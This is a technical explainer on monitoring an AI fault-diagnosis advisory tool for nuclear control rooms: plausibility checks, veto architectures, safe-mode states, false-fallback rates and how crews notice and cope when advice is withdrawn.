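Some diagnoses imply that water or heat is going missing, which a conservation law can test. Suppose the tool diagnoses a leak in the feedwater pipes, which carry water from the feed pumps to three steam generators. The pipes are always full, so unless there is a leak, the flow leaving the pumps equals the flow reaching the steam generators:

r = W_pumps − (W_1 + W_2 + W_3)

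With readings of 1,652 kg/s at the pumps and 549, 551 and 548 kg/s at the steam generators, r is 4 kg/s. Whether that indicates a leak depends on the flow meters. If the random error has a standard deviation of 8 kg/s at the pumps and 3 kg/s at each steam generator, the standard deviation of r is

σ = √(8² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 9.5 kg/s

A threshold of three standard deviations is about 29 kg/s. If the errors are normally distributed, r would exceed it by chance about once in 740 readings. A value of 4 kg/s therefore neither supports the diagnosis nor rules out a leak, because a real leak of 10 kg/s could easily produce it. The monitor can reject a diagnosis of a large leak, but for a small one it should report only that the balance cannot confirm it. Averaging several readings would reduce the random error but not an error in a meter's calibration.

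Operators at pressurised-water reactors already use a water balance to look for leaks from the reactor coolant system. Using a similar balance to decide whether to show an AI diagnosis is only a proposal.

**Procedure entry conditions.** Cho and Lee's interface shows the operator whether the plant meets the entry conditions of the suggested procedure. A monitor could apply the same test before the diagnosis appears. If the procedure for a loss of cooling requires both a high temperature and a low flow, the biased thermometer satisfies only the temperature condition, and the monitor withholds the advice. But many entry conditions are alarms, so if the tool detects a fault two minutes before the first alarm, this check will withhold a correct diagnosis for those two minutes and the crew will lose the early warning.

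A simulator can test a diagnosis in more detail. Software starts the simulator from the plant's current state, adds the suspected fault and compares the simulated readings with the real ones over the next minute or so. This would take longer than the 30 seconds that the crew in the running example can wait. The simulator would also have to be accurate enough that its own errors did not look like a wrong diagnosis.

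The monitor could also compare the AI's diagnosis with one from conventional rules and show it only if the two agree. If the AI is wrong on 5 per cent of events, the rules are wrong on 10 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.5 per cent of events. But on 9.5 per cent of events the AI will be right and the rules wrong, so the monitor will withhold a correct diagnosis. Showing both diagnoses when they differ would avoid this, but the crew would have to decide between them.

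The tool usually finds no condition, and those results need a check too. The display should not show "no abnormal condition" if an alarm linked to one of the 20 conditions is active or a mass balance is outside its threshold.

### A simple checker with a veto

Engineers call this use of checks during operation runtime assurance. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes a common form, the Simplex architecture, which has also influenced flight control and spacecraft. A complex component, not fully verified, controls the system in normal operation. When the system approaches the edge of its safe range, a decision module switches control to a simpler, verified component.

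An advisory tool usually has no second system to switch to. Adelard expects the fallback for most AI systems to be a person, which in a control room means the crew. The decision module then only has to control whether the advice appears on the screen.

This module must be the only route to the screen and simple enough to test thoroughly. If each of the 20 procedures has five true-or-false entry conditions, there are 32 combinations per procedure and 640 in total. Engineers could test all of them in a few minutes, but nobody could test every combination of the 200 signals the model reads.

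Lin, Athe and colleagues built a check into NAMAC, a research system that recommends actions to the operators of advanced reactors (*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, 2020). They tested NAMAC on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in the United States.

In the main test, one of the two coolant pumps slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. A neural network estimated the peak fuel temperature, which no sensor measures, from three sodium temperatures. Another network predicted how hot the fuel would get under each possible response. NAMAC recommended running the second pump at 150 per cent speed and predicted a maximum of 664.1 °C. In the simulator, the fuel reached 655.5 °C with this response, below the limit of 685 °C, and 698.8 °C with no action.

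After the operator follows a recommendation, NAMAC's discrepancy checker compares the predicted peak temperature with the estimate from the latest readings. If they differ by more than a set limit, it alerts the operator and recommends an emergency shutdown. This check comes too late to stop the operator from following a bad recommendation, though it may limit the harm. It is only partly independent, because the network that estimates the temperature also supplies the starting point for the prediction. If that network's estimates are consistently 20 °C too low, the two values may still agree.

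The tests provide little evidence of how well the checker works. Lin and colleagues assumed negligible sensor error, paused the simulator while NAMAC calculated, and used the same simulation program to produce the training data. When the pump slowed faster than in the training data, NAMAC predicted a safe outcome in a significant share of the unsafe cases. The checker is meant to catch such cases, but the researchers left it out of those tests. They say it would detect the anomaly and recommend a shutdown, but they give no detection rate.

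The group returned to the check in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021). A later project, *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker*, explores using a GPT language model to alert the operator to situations outside NAMAC's scope. A language model may recognise a wider range of problems, but engineers cannot test it exhaustively, so it lacks the main advantage of a simple checker.

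The Californian company MSBAI designed GURU for several fields, including the control of very small reactors. The reactor version would not only advise operators but also send commands to equipment under human supervision. AI models propose an action, such as turning one of the drums that control the reactor's power. Software then compares the models' predictions with live plant data and demotes the proposal if the error is too large. Finally, a physics simulation runs about 100 variations of the action and can block it.

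The veto is absolute, so a high score from the AI cannot make up for a simulation result that predicts the fuel will exceed its temperature limit. Another GURU application shows the risk of allowing such trade-offs. In simulations of aircraft teams, the control software weighed collision risk against other goals. After further training, the share of successful runs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent.

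Grosvenor and colleagues describe the physics veto for reactors as a research target. So far, they have built a simplified simulation of reactor control and run what they call a sanity check of an anomaly detector on microreactor data with added disturbances. Their physics software closely reproduced published measurements from real reactors, but that comparison did not test the veto. The best evidence for GURU's rule-based checks comes from aircraft design, where removing them lowered a measure of simulation-grid quality from 98 to 85 per cent.

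### Would a good enough checker replace the AI?

Adelard argues that conventional software can sometimes verify an answer it could not have found. An AI might propose many designs for a component, most of them poor, and a simulation could pick out one that works. This is Adelard's reply to the objection that a plant would not need the AI if conventional software could recognise the right answer for every input.

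The case for using an AI to suggest which diagnosis to test is much weaker when there are only 20 possible diagnoses. If each test takes a tenth of a second, software can test all 20 in two seconds. If exactly one passes, the software has made the diagnosis without the AI.

The AI is more useful when the readings satisfy the entry conditions for several procedures. Suppose they do so for four of the 20. The AI can choose among the four using patterns across all 200 signals. The checker would stop it from naming a condition covered by the other 16 procedures, but could not tell whether it had chosen correctly.

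The AI is therefore most useful when many conditions pass the checks, but the checks then give the least protection. Engineers can measure how often this happens by counting the conditions that pass in each simulated event. If the count is nearly always one, the plant may need only the rules. If it is often ten, the checks will stop few wrong diagnoses, and tests of the AI itself will have to justify using the tool.

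### Faults that the tool and its monitor share

A monitor can confirm a wrong diagnosis if it uses the same faulty data as the tool. Suppose the flow meter at steam generator 1 starts reading 60 kg/s too low, and the tool diagnoses a feedwater leak. The monitor's mass balance uses the same meter, so r rises from 4 to 64 kg/s, above the threshold of 29 kg/s, and the monitor confirms the diagnosis.

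Other instruments can reveal the error. The meter now shows 489 kg/s of water entering the steam generator, while about 549 kg/s of steam is leaving it. If both figures were right, the steam generator would be losing 3.6 tonnes of water a minute and its water level would fall. If the level does not fall, the flow meter is probably wrong.

NAMAC has a similar weakness. Its temperature estimates were most sensitive to failures of the sodium thermometer in the reactor's high-pressure plenum. The discrepancy checker relies on the same estimates, so a fault in that thermometer could affect both the recommendation and the check.

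Separate sensors are not always independent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that redundant components may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply. Two thermometers that the same technician calibrated against the same faulty reference would agree and both be wrong. Simulators can also cause shared errors. If a simulator represents a pump badly, an AI trained on its data and a monitor that uses the simulator to check the AI's diagnosis may make the same mistake.

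A few shared faults can cancel most of the benefit of a second diagnosis. In the earlier example, the AI's errors and the rules' errors were independent, so both were wrong on only 0.5 per cent of events. If a bad sensor misleads both on 2 per cent of events, and their overall error rates stay the same, that figure rises to about 2.2 per cent, more than four times as high.

Engineers can look for shared faults before the tool enters service. For each of the 20 conditions, they can list the sensors, data links and software that the AI and the monitor each depend on. They can then bias each shared sensor in a simulator and see whether the monitor accepts the wrong diagnosis. Where a quantity has only one instrument and can't be calculated from other measurements, the control-room display will show the same false value as the tool. The crew may then have to send someone to read a local gauge.

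## How does the tool enter safe mode, and how does it return?

The tool should enter safe mode only after more than one failed check, because otherwise the display could switch between advice and no advice every 10 seconds. It needs rules for how many failures trigger safe mode, how much advice to remove and when to restore it. Nuclear plants have no established practice for this with AI, so the scheme below for the running example is invented. It draws on published proposals and lessons from an aircraft accident.

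### Three states

A monitor is of little use unless its designers have decided what happens when it detects a problem. Adelard expects every monitor to have a recovery strategy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what designers should specify for each monitored condition: the assumption behind it, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the problem. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper on AI agents, similarly calls for a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named owner for each safety property.

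The tool in the running example has a normal state and two forms of safe mode, restricted and withdrawn. In the normal state, it shows its diagnosis and the matching procedure. In the restricted state, it shows trend graphs of plant readings but no diagnosis. In the withdrawn state, it shows only a notice that no advice is available.

| Change | Trigger | Delay | What the screen shows | Who may reverse it |
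|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to restricted | Three results in a row fail the same check of confidence, inputs or diagnosis | 20 s after the first failure | Trends of signals that pass their checks, the reason, and any diagnosis just removed | Supervisor, after the checks have passed for 5 minutes; engineers after a third fallback in one shift |
| Normal or restricted to withdrawn | No heartbeat, old plant data or a failed shift test | 25 s after the last heartbeat; 20 s for old data; none for a failed test | "No advice", the reason and the time | Supervisor, after a successful restart; engineers after a failed test |
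| Withdrawn to restricted | The tool has restarted and passed its version and replay tests | At least 200 s | Trends and "Diagnosis not yet available" | Supervisor at any time; monitors automatically |
| Restricted to normal | The checks have passed for 5 minutes and the supervisor presses reset | At least 5 minutes | A new result with its time | Supervisor at any time; monitors automatically |

The delays apply only to changes of state. The display omits any result that fails a check, even if the next one passes, so the crew does not see a rejected diagnosis while the tool counts to three.

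The restricted state is for problems that cast doubt on the diagnosis but not on all the data. If two thermometers disagree, the other 198 signals may still be sound, and graphs of them can help the crew. A frozen data link makes the graphs unreliable too, so the tool should withdraw them.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for an explicit limit on what a system may do in a degraded mode. In the restricted state, that limit should also prevent the tool from indicating a diagnosis indirectly. For example, if the tool coloured the cooling system red on a plant diagram, the crew could easily guess the withheld diagnosis.

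The notice should give the cause of the fallback, and the crash of Air France flight 447 is a good argument for this. The Airbus A330 fell into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Several of the aircraft's systems detected the inconsistent speeds, but the pilots received messages only about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and none saying that the systems had rejected the speed measurements.

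The notice should also name any diagnosis the tool has just removed. A crew already following the procedure for a loss of cooling needs to know that the tool no longer supports that diagnosis.

### False fallbacks

If a monitor wrongly rejects 0.1 per cent of sound results and each rejection causes a fallback, the crew will lose sound advice about 4.3 times in a shift that produces 4,320 sound results.

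A persistence rule reduces this number by requiring several failures in a row. If the errors are independent, the expected number of false fallbacks with a three-in-a-row rule is

4,320 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.000004 per shift

or about one in 300 years. The rule adds only 20 seconds, because the second and third results arrive 10 and 20 seconds after the first.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A noisy sensor can stay noisy for an hour, and a harmless but unusual arrangement of pumps can last all day. Let c be the chance that one false rejection is followed directly by another. With N results per shift, a false-rejection rate of p and a rule that requires k rejections in a row, the expected number of false fallbacks is about

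F = N · p · (1 − c) · c^(k−1)

Here N · p is the number of false rejections, and multiplying by (1 − c) gives the number of separate runs they form. The last term is the share of runs that last long enough to trigger a fallback. For the running example:

| Chance that another false rejection follows | One rejection | Three in a row | Six in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 4.3 | 0.000004 | Practically 0 |
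| 50% | 2.2 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

If a false rejection has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, the three-in-a-row rule allows about one false fallback every two shifts, more than 100,000 times as many as if errors were independent. At 90 per cent, even waiting for six rejections does little to prevent false fallbacks, and it adds a 50-second delay. Engineers therefore have to measure how false rejections cluster in recorded plant data, because multiplying the single-result rate by itself will greatly underestimate false fallbacks.

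Requiring three failures in a row also delays the response to real faults. If a monitor detects a certain fault in only half of the results, and these detections are independent, three in a row will take an average of 14 results, or more than two minutes. Requiring three failures in the last five results would trigger safe mode sooner but cause more false fallbacks.

Each additional monitor adds false rejections. Six monitors that each wrongly reject 0.1 per cent of results, independently of each other, would together reject about 26 sound results per shift, or one every 28 minutes. With the three-in-a-row rule and a 50 per cent chance of repetition, they would cause about 3.2 false fallbacks per shift. To reduce this to one a week, each monitor's false-rejection rate would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.002 per cent.

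The reactor protection system limits false trips by requiring two of four channels to agree. This works because all four measure the same quantity. The tool's monitors check different things, and only the one that compares the two thermometers would catch the thermometer that reads 10 °C too high. If a second monitor had to agree, the tool would miss the fault.

### Conditions for returning

A persistence rule does not stop the tool from switching in and out of safe mode over longer periods. If the difference between the two thermometers drifts between 4.8 and 5.2 °C every few minutes, a single threshold of 5 °C will repeatedly put the tool into safe mode and release it.

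Control engineers usually solve this with hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for leaving a state and returning to it. The tool could enter the restricted state when the difference exceeds 5 °C and become eligible to return only when the difference has stayed below 3 °C for five minutes (30 results). For the confidence score, the two thresholds could be 0.90 and 0.95. The return threshold has to allow for ordinary disagreement between healthy instruments. If two healthy thermometers often differ by 3.5 °C, a return threshold of 3 °C could keep the tool in the restricted state indefinitely.

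Designers also have to decide whether the tool should return to normal operation by itself. *Degradation and Recovery* proposes that it should, switching modes automatically when a fault appears and switching back on recovery. The alternative is latching, in which the tool stays in safe mode until a person resets it, even if every check now passes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* favours something close to latching, in which a system should resume only after the problem is resolved and someone has renewed its authority to act.

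The Air France accident supports latching. When the airspeed measurements became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the pilots would have had to press a button to restore them. But the flight directors, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times without any action by the crew. They could return in a different mode, which the pilots could discover only by reading another part of the display.

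The BEA argued that the bars' return made them more credible, because it implied that their indications were valid. It concluded that the difference between the flight directors and the autopilot probably played a role in the accident, although it could not establish that the pilot followed the bars. It recommended that the European regulator review when the crew should have to re-engage the flight directors.

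An AI diagnosis could mislead a crew in the same way. If "loss of cooling" disappeared for a minute and then returned, operators might reasonably assume that the tool had checked and confirmed the diagnosis, when a faulty reading had merely drifted back across a threshold. A supervisor who has to press reset has a reason to look at the cause first.

Latching is practical only if false fallbacks are rare, because the tool stays off until someone resets it. If the supervisor takes an average of 30 minutes to do so, 3.2 false fallbacks per shift would leave the crew without advice for more than an hour and a half. With one false fallback a week, the loss would average about two minutes per shift.

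The reset button should not work while a check is still failing, or crews may start using it to silence the notice. Repeated resets are also a warning sign. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting repeated automatic recovery, and a similar limit makes sense for manual resets. In the running example, only an engineer can reset the tool after its third fallback in a shift.

### What a restarted tool must rebuild

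A restarted tool may be able to answer within seconds, before it has the information it needs to answer well. *Degradation and Recovery* points out that a restarted AI agent begins with an empty context. It suggests saving regular checkpoints and short summaries of the plant's state for the agent to load when it starts.

Suppose the fault classifier bases each diagnosis on the last five minutes of readings. If it restarts 20 minutes into a slow leak, it will have no record of how the leak began and may classify a low but steady water level as normal. It should load archived readings from before the first alarm and process them in order. The input checks must also run on these readings, because bad data may have caused the crash.

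The tool also needs the correct time and the current status of equipment, such as whether a pump is out for maintenance. The plant should store the monitors' counts and latches outside the tool. Otherwise restarting the tool would clear them, and a crew could bring back rejected advice that way.

Restoring a checkpoint can restore the original fault along with the context. If a language model misread an alarm and recorded the mistake in its summary, it would read that mistake again after the restart. It is safer to rebuild the context from plant data where possible and to use the model's summaries only for information that exists nowhere else, such as what an operator typed during the event.

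Under the rules in the table, a full return takes at least 500 seconds, with 200 for the replay and at least 300 of passed checks. In the event described earlier, the crew had 600 seconds and could diagnose the problem unaided in 330, so a tool that crashed at the first alarm would return too late to help. A second copy that runs continuously and keeps its own history could take over much sooner. This would help after a hardware failure, but a software fault that stopped the first copy would probably stop the second too.

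### The cost of withdrawing advice

Shutdown is a defined safe state for a reactor. The fuel still needs cooling, but the plant has equipment and procedures for that. A false trip costs money and disturbs the plant, but engineers can usually accept a few in order to catch real emergencies.

Withdrawing advice has no such clear benefit. Fallbacks are most likely during unusual events, when readings change quickly, instruments disagree and the plant moves away from the conditions in the training data. These are also the events in which a crew may most want help. Robots present a similar problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains that stopping at once can be dangerous if the robot is balancing or supporting a person.

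The main argument for withdrawal is that the crew can manage without the tool. Losing its advice should only return them to a way of working already accepted as safe at the plant. One precedent is COLSS, a computer that helps operators at some US reactors keep the core within its operating limits. If COLSS is out of service, operators can monitor those limits on the safety-grade calculators that trip the reactor, according to an NRC training text. But those calculators display the same quantities as COLSS, whereas a crew that loses the tool's diagnosis has to work it out themselves.

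The argument also assumes that people who lose advice perform as well as people who never had it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians. Each clinician treated nine patients on paper, first without AI and then with predictions for three possible causes of breathing failure. For some clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to them. These were the results for the predictions that the AI withheld or should have withheld:

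| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the advice prevented almost all of the additional unneeded treatments but none of the additional missed ones. Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between no AI and withheld advice, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the absence of AI advice about a condition to mean the patient did not have it, even though the instructions warned them against this.

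The stall warning on the Air France flight could mislead pilots in a similar way. It stopped whenever the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, even though the aircraft was still stalling. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped. The safe-mode notice in the control room must therefore look nothing like "no abnormal condition".

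The clinical results may not carry over to nuclear crews, who work in teams, follow written procedures and would train with the tool. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference. The study is still a good reason for designers to test crews that have just lost the tool, since they may perform differently from crews that never had one.

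Withdrawing advice may also affect how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it at random. The advice was equally good in both groups. Withholding some of it made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the rest, but tended to make others less willing.

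### Withdraw, mark as doubtful or hold?

Whether to remove a suspect diagnosis depends mostly on how often suspect diagnoses turn out to be right. Suppose simulator trials show that crews choose the right procedure in time in 95 per cent of events with correct advice, 80 per cent with no advice and 60 per cent with wrong advice. If a share q of the rejected diagnoses are in fact correct, showing them and removing them are equally good when

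95q + 60(1 − q) = 80

which gives q = 57 per cent. If fewer than 57 per cent of the rejected diagnoses are correct, the tool should remove them. If losing the tool disrupts the crew, so that it succeeds in only 75 per cent of events, the break-even point falls to 43 per cent.

Suppose that the tool misdiagnoses 5 per cent of events and that the monitor catches 80 per cent of those errors. If the monitor also rejects 2 per cent of correct diagnoses, about 32 per cent of the diagnoses it rejects are correct, and removing the rejected diagnoses helps the crew. If it rejects 10 per cent of correct diagnoses, that share rises to 70 per cent, and removing the rejected diagnoses does more harm than good. A monitor can perform very well on quiet shifts and still reject 10 per cent of correct diagnoses during real events, so engineers need to measure its false-rejection rate separately on simulated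 events.

**Immediate withdrawal** is best when the evidence against the advice is strong. A diagnosis has little value if it relies on 20-minute-old data or contradicts a reliable mass balance. The reason for the withdrawal can still be useful. For example, a report that the readings match none of the tool's 20 conditions hints to the crew that the usual abnormal procedures may not fit.

Marking the advice as doubtful keeps information that may be correct. This option is most attractive when a low confidence score is the only problem, because operators can compare the suggested diagnosis with the procedure's entry conditions. But they may remember the diagnosis and forget the warning, then look for evidence that supports the diagnosis and overlook other explanations.

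The warning and the advice may affect people separately. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied a wildlife conservation task in which an AI left some decisions to people. Telling people that the AI had deferred and showing them its prediction had distinct effects on their accuracy. A nuclear plant would therefore have to test doubtful advice separately rather than infer its effect from trials of normal advice and full withdrawal.

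Holding the last answer prevents flicker when a single result is late or fails a check. Most plant conditions change little in 10 seconds, so a diagnosis of a feedwater leak will probably still be right one result later. But the tool should not keep showing "no abnormal condition" when the first alarms arrive. It could hold a named fault for up to 20 seconds, with the diagnosis's age shown beside it, and remove "no abnormal condition" as soon as a check fails or an alarm sounds.

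In the running example, the restricted state omits low-confidence diagnoses because nobody has shown that operators use them well. If simulator trials showed that crews did better with a diagnosis marked as low-confidence than with none, the tool should no longer withhold a diagnosis for low confidence alone. It should still withhold advice based on old data or contradictory readings.

### Restricting advice when operators are overloaded

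The monitors described so far check the plant data, the model or its answer. NuHF-Claw, the research prototype by Xiao and colleagues, also estimates how busy the operator is and how likely they are to make a mistake, and restricts the AI when the risk is too high.

First, a neural network identifies an event from plant data. Other software then turns the relevant procedure into a sequence of actions on the control-room screens. A simulated operator, built on a psychological model of attention, memory and movement, works through the sequence to estimate the workload and time required. Meanwhile, a language model estimates the chance of a mental error, such as misunderstanding the situation.

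A component called the safety gate combines these estimates into one risk figure and compares it with preset limits. If the risk is low, the AI may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the AI may only suggest actions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator must approve each one.

In the running example, the crew has 600 seconds and needs a median of 510. With the spread that Xiao and colleagues assume, there is a 28 per cent chance that it will need more than 600. A gate with a limit of, say, 10 per cent would restrict the AI throughout such an event, even if the AI's diagnosis was correct.

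Xiao and colleagues tried NuHF-Claw on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor design. Graduate students each spent 20 to 40 minutes carrying out parts of a reactor shutdown, and their pay rewarded speed. The paper gives the number of participants as three in one place and six in another. NuHF-Claw predicted a workload score of about 56 for the busiest of three operator roles, and 33 and 37 for the other two. Xiao and colleagues report that the tool's workload estimates agreed with the participants' questionnaires and that its time estimates closely matched their recorded mouse movements.

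These results concern the estimates that feed the gate. The paper does not report how often the gate restricted the AI, whether those restrictions were right, or whether they reduced participants' errors. Trials with working control-room crews are still to come. The language model can take 150 seconds to estimate risk, which is a quarter of the crew's time in the running example, and the operator's workload may have changed completely by then.

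The design also worsens the problem of withdrawn help, because it restricts the AI when the operator is struggling. This is defensible for a system that can operate equipment or change screens, since an overloaded operator may not notice a wrong action. NuHF-Claw still offers suggestions, but it adds a risk explanation to read and an approval to give when the operator has the least time.

High workload is a poor reason to put an advisory tool into safe mode, because the crew already takes every action. Simplifying the display would make more sense, for example by showing one diagnosis and its entry conditions and hiding the rest until the operator asks for it.

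## How do operators notice a fallback and carry on without the tool?

Control-room crews can usually manage without an aid once they know they have lost it, but they do not always notice the loss. At one US plant in 1992, all the overhead alarms stopped working and the crew did not notice for 90 minutes. Safe mode therefore has to be obvious, and crews need practice diagnosing faults without the tool.

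The main source on this problem is the NRC's December 2025 study of degraded digital equipment, which covers digital instruments and controls in general, not AI. Its first draft dates from 2010, and in 2020 the NRC added the resulting guidance to NUREG-0700, the guidelines its staff use to review control-room displays.

### Ninety minutes without alarms

Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey had recently installed a computer system to run the alarm windows above its control boards. On 13 December 1992, a crew member most likely typed the wrong keys at the system's workstation, according to NRC inspectors. A panel switch was also in the wrong position. Together, these put the computer into a mode in which it waited for further commands. None came, and the computer sent no alarms to the windows while it waited.

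At first, nothing in the control room indicated a failure, because the alarm windows stayed unlit, as they do when nothing is wrong. Eventually a control room printer produced a fault message, and an operator noticed that the matching window had not lit up. The crew then reset the system and the alarms returned, as Lochbaum (2013) recounts in *Fission Stories #132*.

The inspectors found that the loss had no safety consequences. But the plant had no procedure for it, had never practised it in the simulator and had not trained operators to check the alarm system routinely. The operators that night had not known that the alarms were gone. In a later simulator demonstration, operators responded well to several events without the overhead alarms.

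Other reactors had similar failures. At Callaway in Missouri, engineers reviewing plant data in October 1992 discovered that all the control-room alarms had been out of service two days earlier without the operators knowing, according to NRC inspectors. In 1995, the alarms at Salem's other unit stopped responding while its reactor had no fuel. Operators restored them within an hour, according to the Laka Foundation's *Salem Unit 1 Loss of Control Room Annunciators*.

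Ibarra (1993), in *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events*, counted 110 substantial losses of alarms or plant computers at US plants between January 1985 and March 1993. On average, the alarms were out for about two hours and the computers for about four. Ibarra concluded that losing the alarms added little risk while a reactor was at power, because other instruments give the same information and emergency procedures do not depend on the alarms. The analysis did not cover shut-down reactors, although more than half of the alarm losses happened during shutdown or at low power, when many automatic safety functions may be unavailable.

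Ibarra also expected that if something else went wrong during an unnoticed loss, operators would probably realise at once that the alarms had failed. This is plausible, since a disturbance normally sets off many alarms. The crew in the running example would be less likely to realise at once that their tool had failed, because it covers only 20 conditions and they do not expect it to name every fault. If the tool froze on a quiet shift and the crew took 90 minutes to notice, they would miss 540 results, nearly all of which would have been "no abnormal condition".

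### When instruments mislead the crew

The best control-room evidence on false information comes from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which put two crews through five simulated accidents each. All the instruments worked in one accident, and some readings were missing or false in the other four. The crews noticed the failures in most of the scenarios, according to the NRC. Typically, someone pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew, who then compared it with other instruments. In some cases they took an action, such as opening a valve, and watched whether the reading changed as it should.

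The crews missed instrument failures when they were concentrating on another part of the accident or on the details of a procedure. Failed instruments caused confusion at first, made the accidents take longer to manage and sometimes led the crews to the wrong procedure. The operators said they trusted the displays less when readings were false than when readings were missing. This gives some support for withdrawing doubtful advice, although the study had only two crews and concerned instruments rather than diagnoses.

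False readings are harder to spot when software uses them to calculate other values. Suppose a tank has a level sensor and a flow meter on its outlet, but no meter on its inlet. Software can calculate the inflow as

W_in = W_out + A · (rate of change of level)

where A is the tank's cross-section. If A is 2 m² and 10 litres a second flow in and out, the level is steady. Now the level sensor starts to drift upwards by 1 mm a second. The calculated inflow rises to 12 litres a second, so the display shows a tank that is filling because more water is entering than leaving. The picture makes sense, but it is wrong. A flow meter on the inlet would still read 10 litres a second, and the contradiction would point to the level sensor.

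Reising and Sanderson tested this effect on 44 students running a simulated pasteuriser. Half used a graphical display that showed how the measurements were related, and half used a conventional piping diagram. Within each half, 11 students had a full set of sensors and 11 had a minimum set, with software calculating the missing values. The group with the graphical display and the full set diagnosed faults best. The other three groups were right less than half the time, and the group with the graphical display and the minimum set did worst.

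In its restricted state, the tool in the running example shows trend graphs. The graphs should show measured values where possible and clearly label any values calculated by software. In its guidance, the NRC asks for the same distinction on control-room displays.

The graphs should also be separate. Moray and colleagues tested a display that combined 35 sensor readings into one picture of the plant's steam cycle. It helped students and professional operators detect and diagnose faults. But when a single sensor failed, the whole picture became physically meaningless even though the plant was normal. On separate gauges, the other 34 readings were still usable. The researchers did not measure how much the distorted picture harmed diagnosis.

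### A controller that fails without an alarm

The NRC study also includes a paper analysis of a digital controller at an operating pressurised-water reactor. The controller sets the position of the main valve that regulates feedwater flow to a steam generator. The analysts took 22 ways in which its signals or power supply could fail and worked out what the operators would see in each case:

| Effect of the failure | Number of failures | What operators see |
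|---|---|---|
| Automatic control of the valve is lost and operators must take over | 5 | Information on a display, but no alarm |
| Automatic control continues with reduced functions | 9 | Some indication of a failure |
| Automatic control continues with reduced functions | 8 | Nothing |

The five failures in the first row are the most urgent because the reactor may trip if the operators do not take over in time. The eight invisible failures may do no harm until something else fails.

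In one case, the water level on the controller's display falls to zero although the real level is normal. The controller does not use this signal, so it keeps working properly. An operator who believed the display could add feedwater until the high level tripped the reactor. The analysts consider this unlikely because other instruments would show the true level.

Engineers could analyse the advisory tool in the same way, by listing its possible failures and drawing the screen the crew would see after each one. If a failure produces the same screen as normal operation, they need to change the display. The analysis takes much less time than a simulator trial, but it doesn't show whether a busy crew would notice the difference between screens.

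### A screen that cannot mean "all is well"

The feedwater system has two screens that go blank after about 10 minutes without input and come back when someone touches them or a deviation alarm occurs. A blank screen is therefore normal on that system. An advisory tool should never have a normal blank screen, because several very different situations could produce one:

| Situation | What the crew should see |
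|---|---|
| The tool works and finds no fault | "No abnormal condition", with the time of the result |
| Restricted state | "Diagnosis unavailable: cooling thermometers disagree", above the trend graphs |
| Withdrawn state | "No advice since 14:00:35: plant data too old", across the whole panel |
| The screen has failed | A separate status lamp that has gone out |

The wording is invented, but it follows the NRC guidelines in several ways. They call for a distinct change in the display when information is no longer valid, help in finding the cause of a failure, and a feature that shows the display is working, such as the date and time. For the advisory tool, the time of the last result is a better sign than a clock, which the display computer could keep running while the diagnostic model is frozen.

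A status lamp can be misleading too. At the Perry plant in Ohio in 2007, a power supply for the digital feedwater system had degraded so far that it could not carry the full load when a second supply failed. The degraded supply's status light still indicated normal operation. Both turbine-driven feedwater pumps tripped, followed by the reactor. The advisory tool's lamp should therefore stay lit only while new results are reaching the screen, not whenever the computer has power.

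The guidelines also say that an alert's strength should match how urgently the operator must respond, with an alarm if immediate action is necessary. On a quiet shift, a short tone and a permanent notice would probably be enough for a fallback. If the crew is already following a procedure the tool suggested, they need to recheck it at once, which justifies an alarm.

The notice should also tell the crew what to do next. For failures of automatic systems, the guidelines recommend showing the necessary manual actions or pointing to the right procedure. The tool could display "Use alarm response procedures" along with the reason for the fallback. The crew should be able to request a status check at any time without disturbing the plant.

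These recommendations rest on plant experience, older standards and expert review as well as experiments. None of the experiments that the NRC describes compared different ways of announcing a failure. A clear notice is probably better than a blank screen, but nobody knows whether giving the reason for the failure helps a crew diagnose the plant faster or just gives them more to read.

### Confusion about the mode

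In mode confusion, operators believe a system is in one mode when it is in another. At Salem, the alarm computer was waiting for commands while the crew assumed it was showing alarms.

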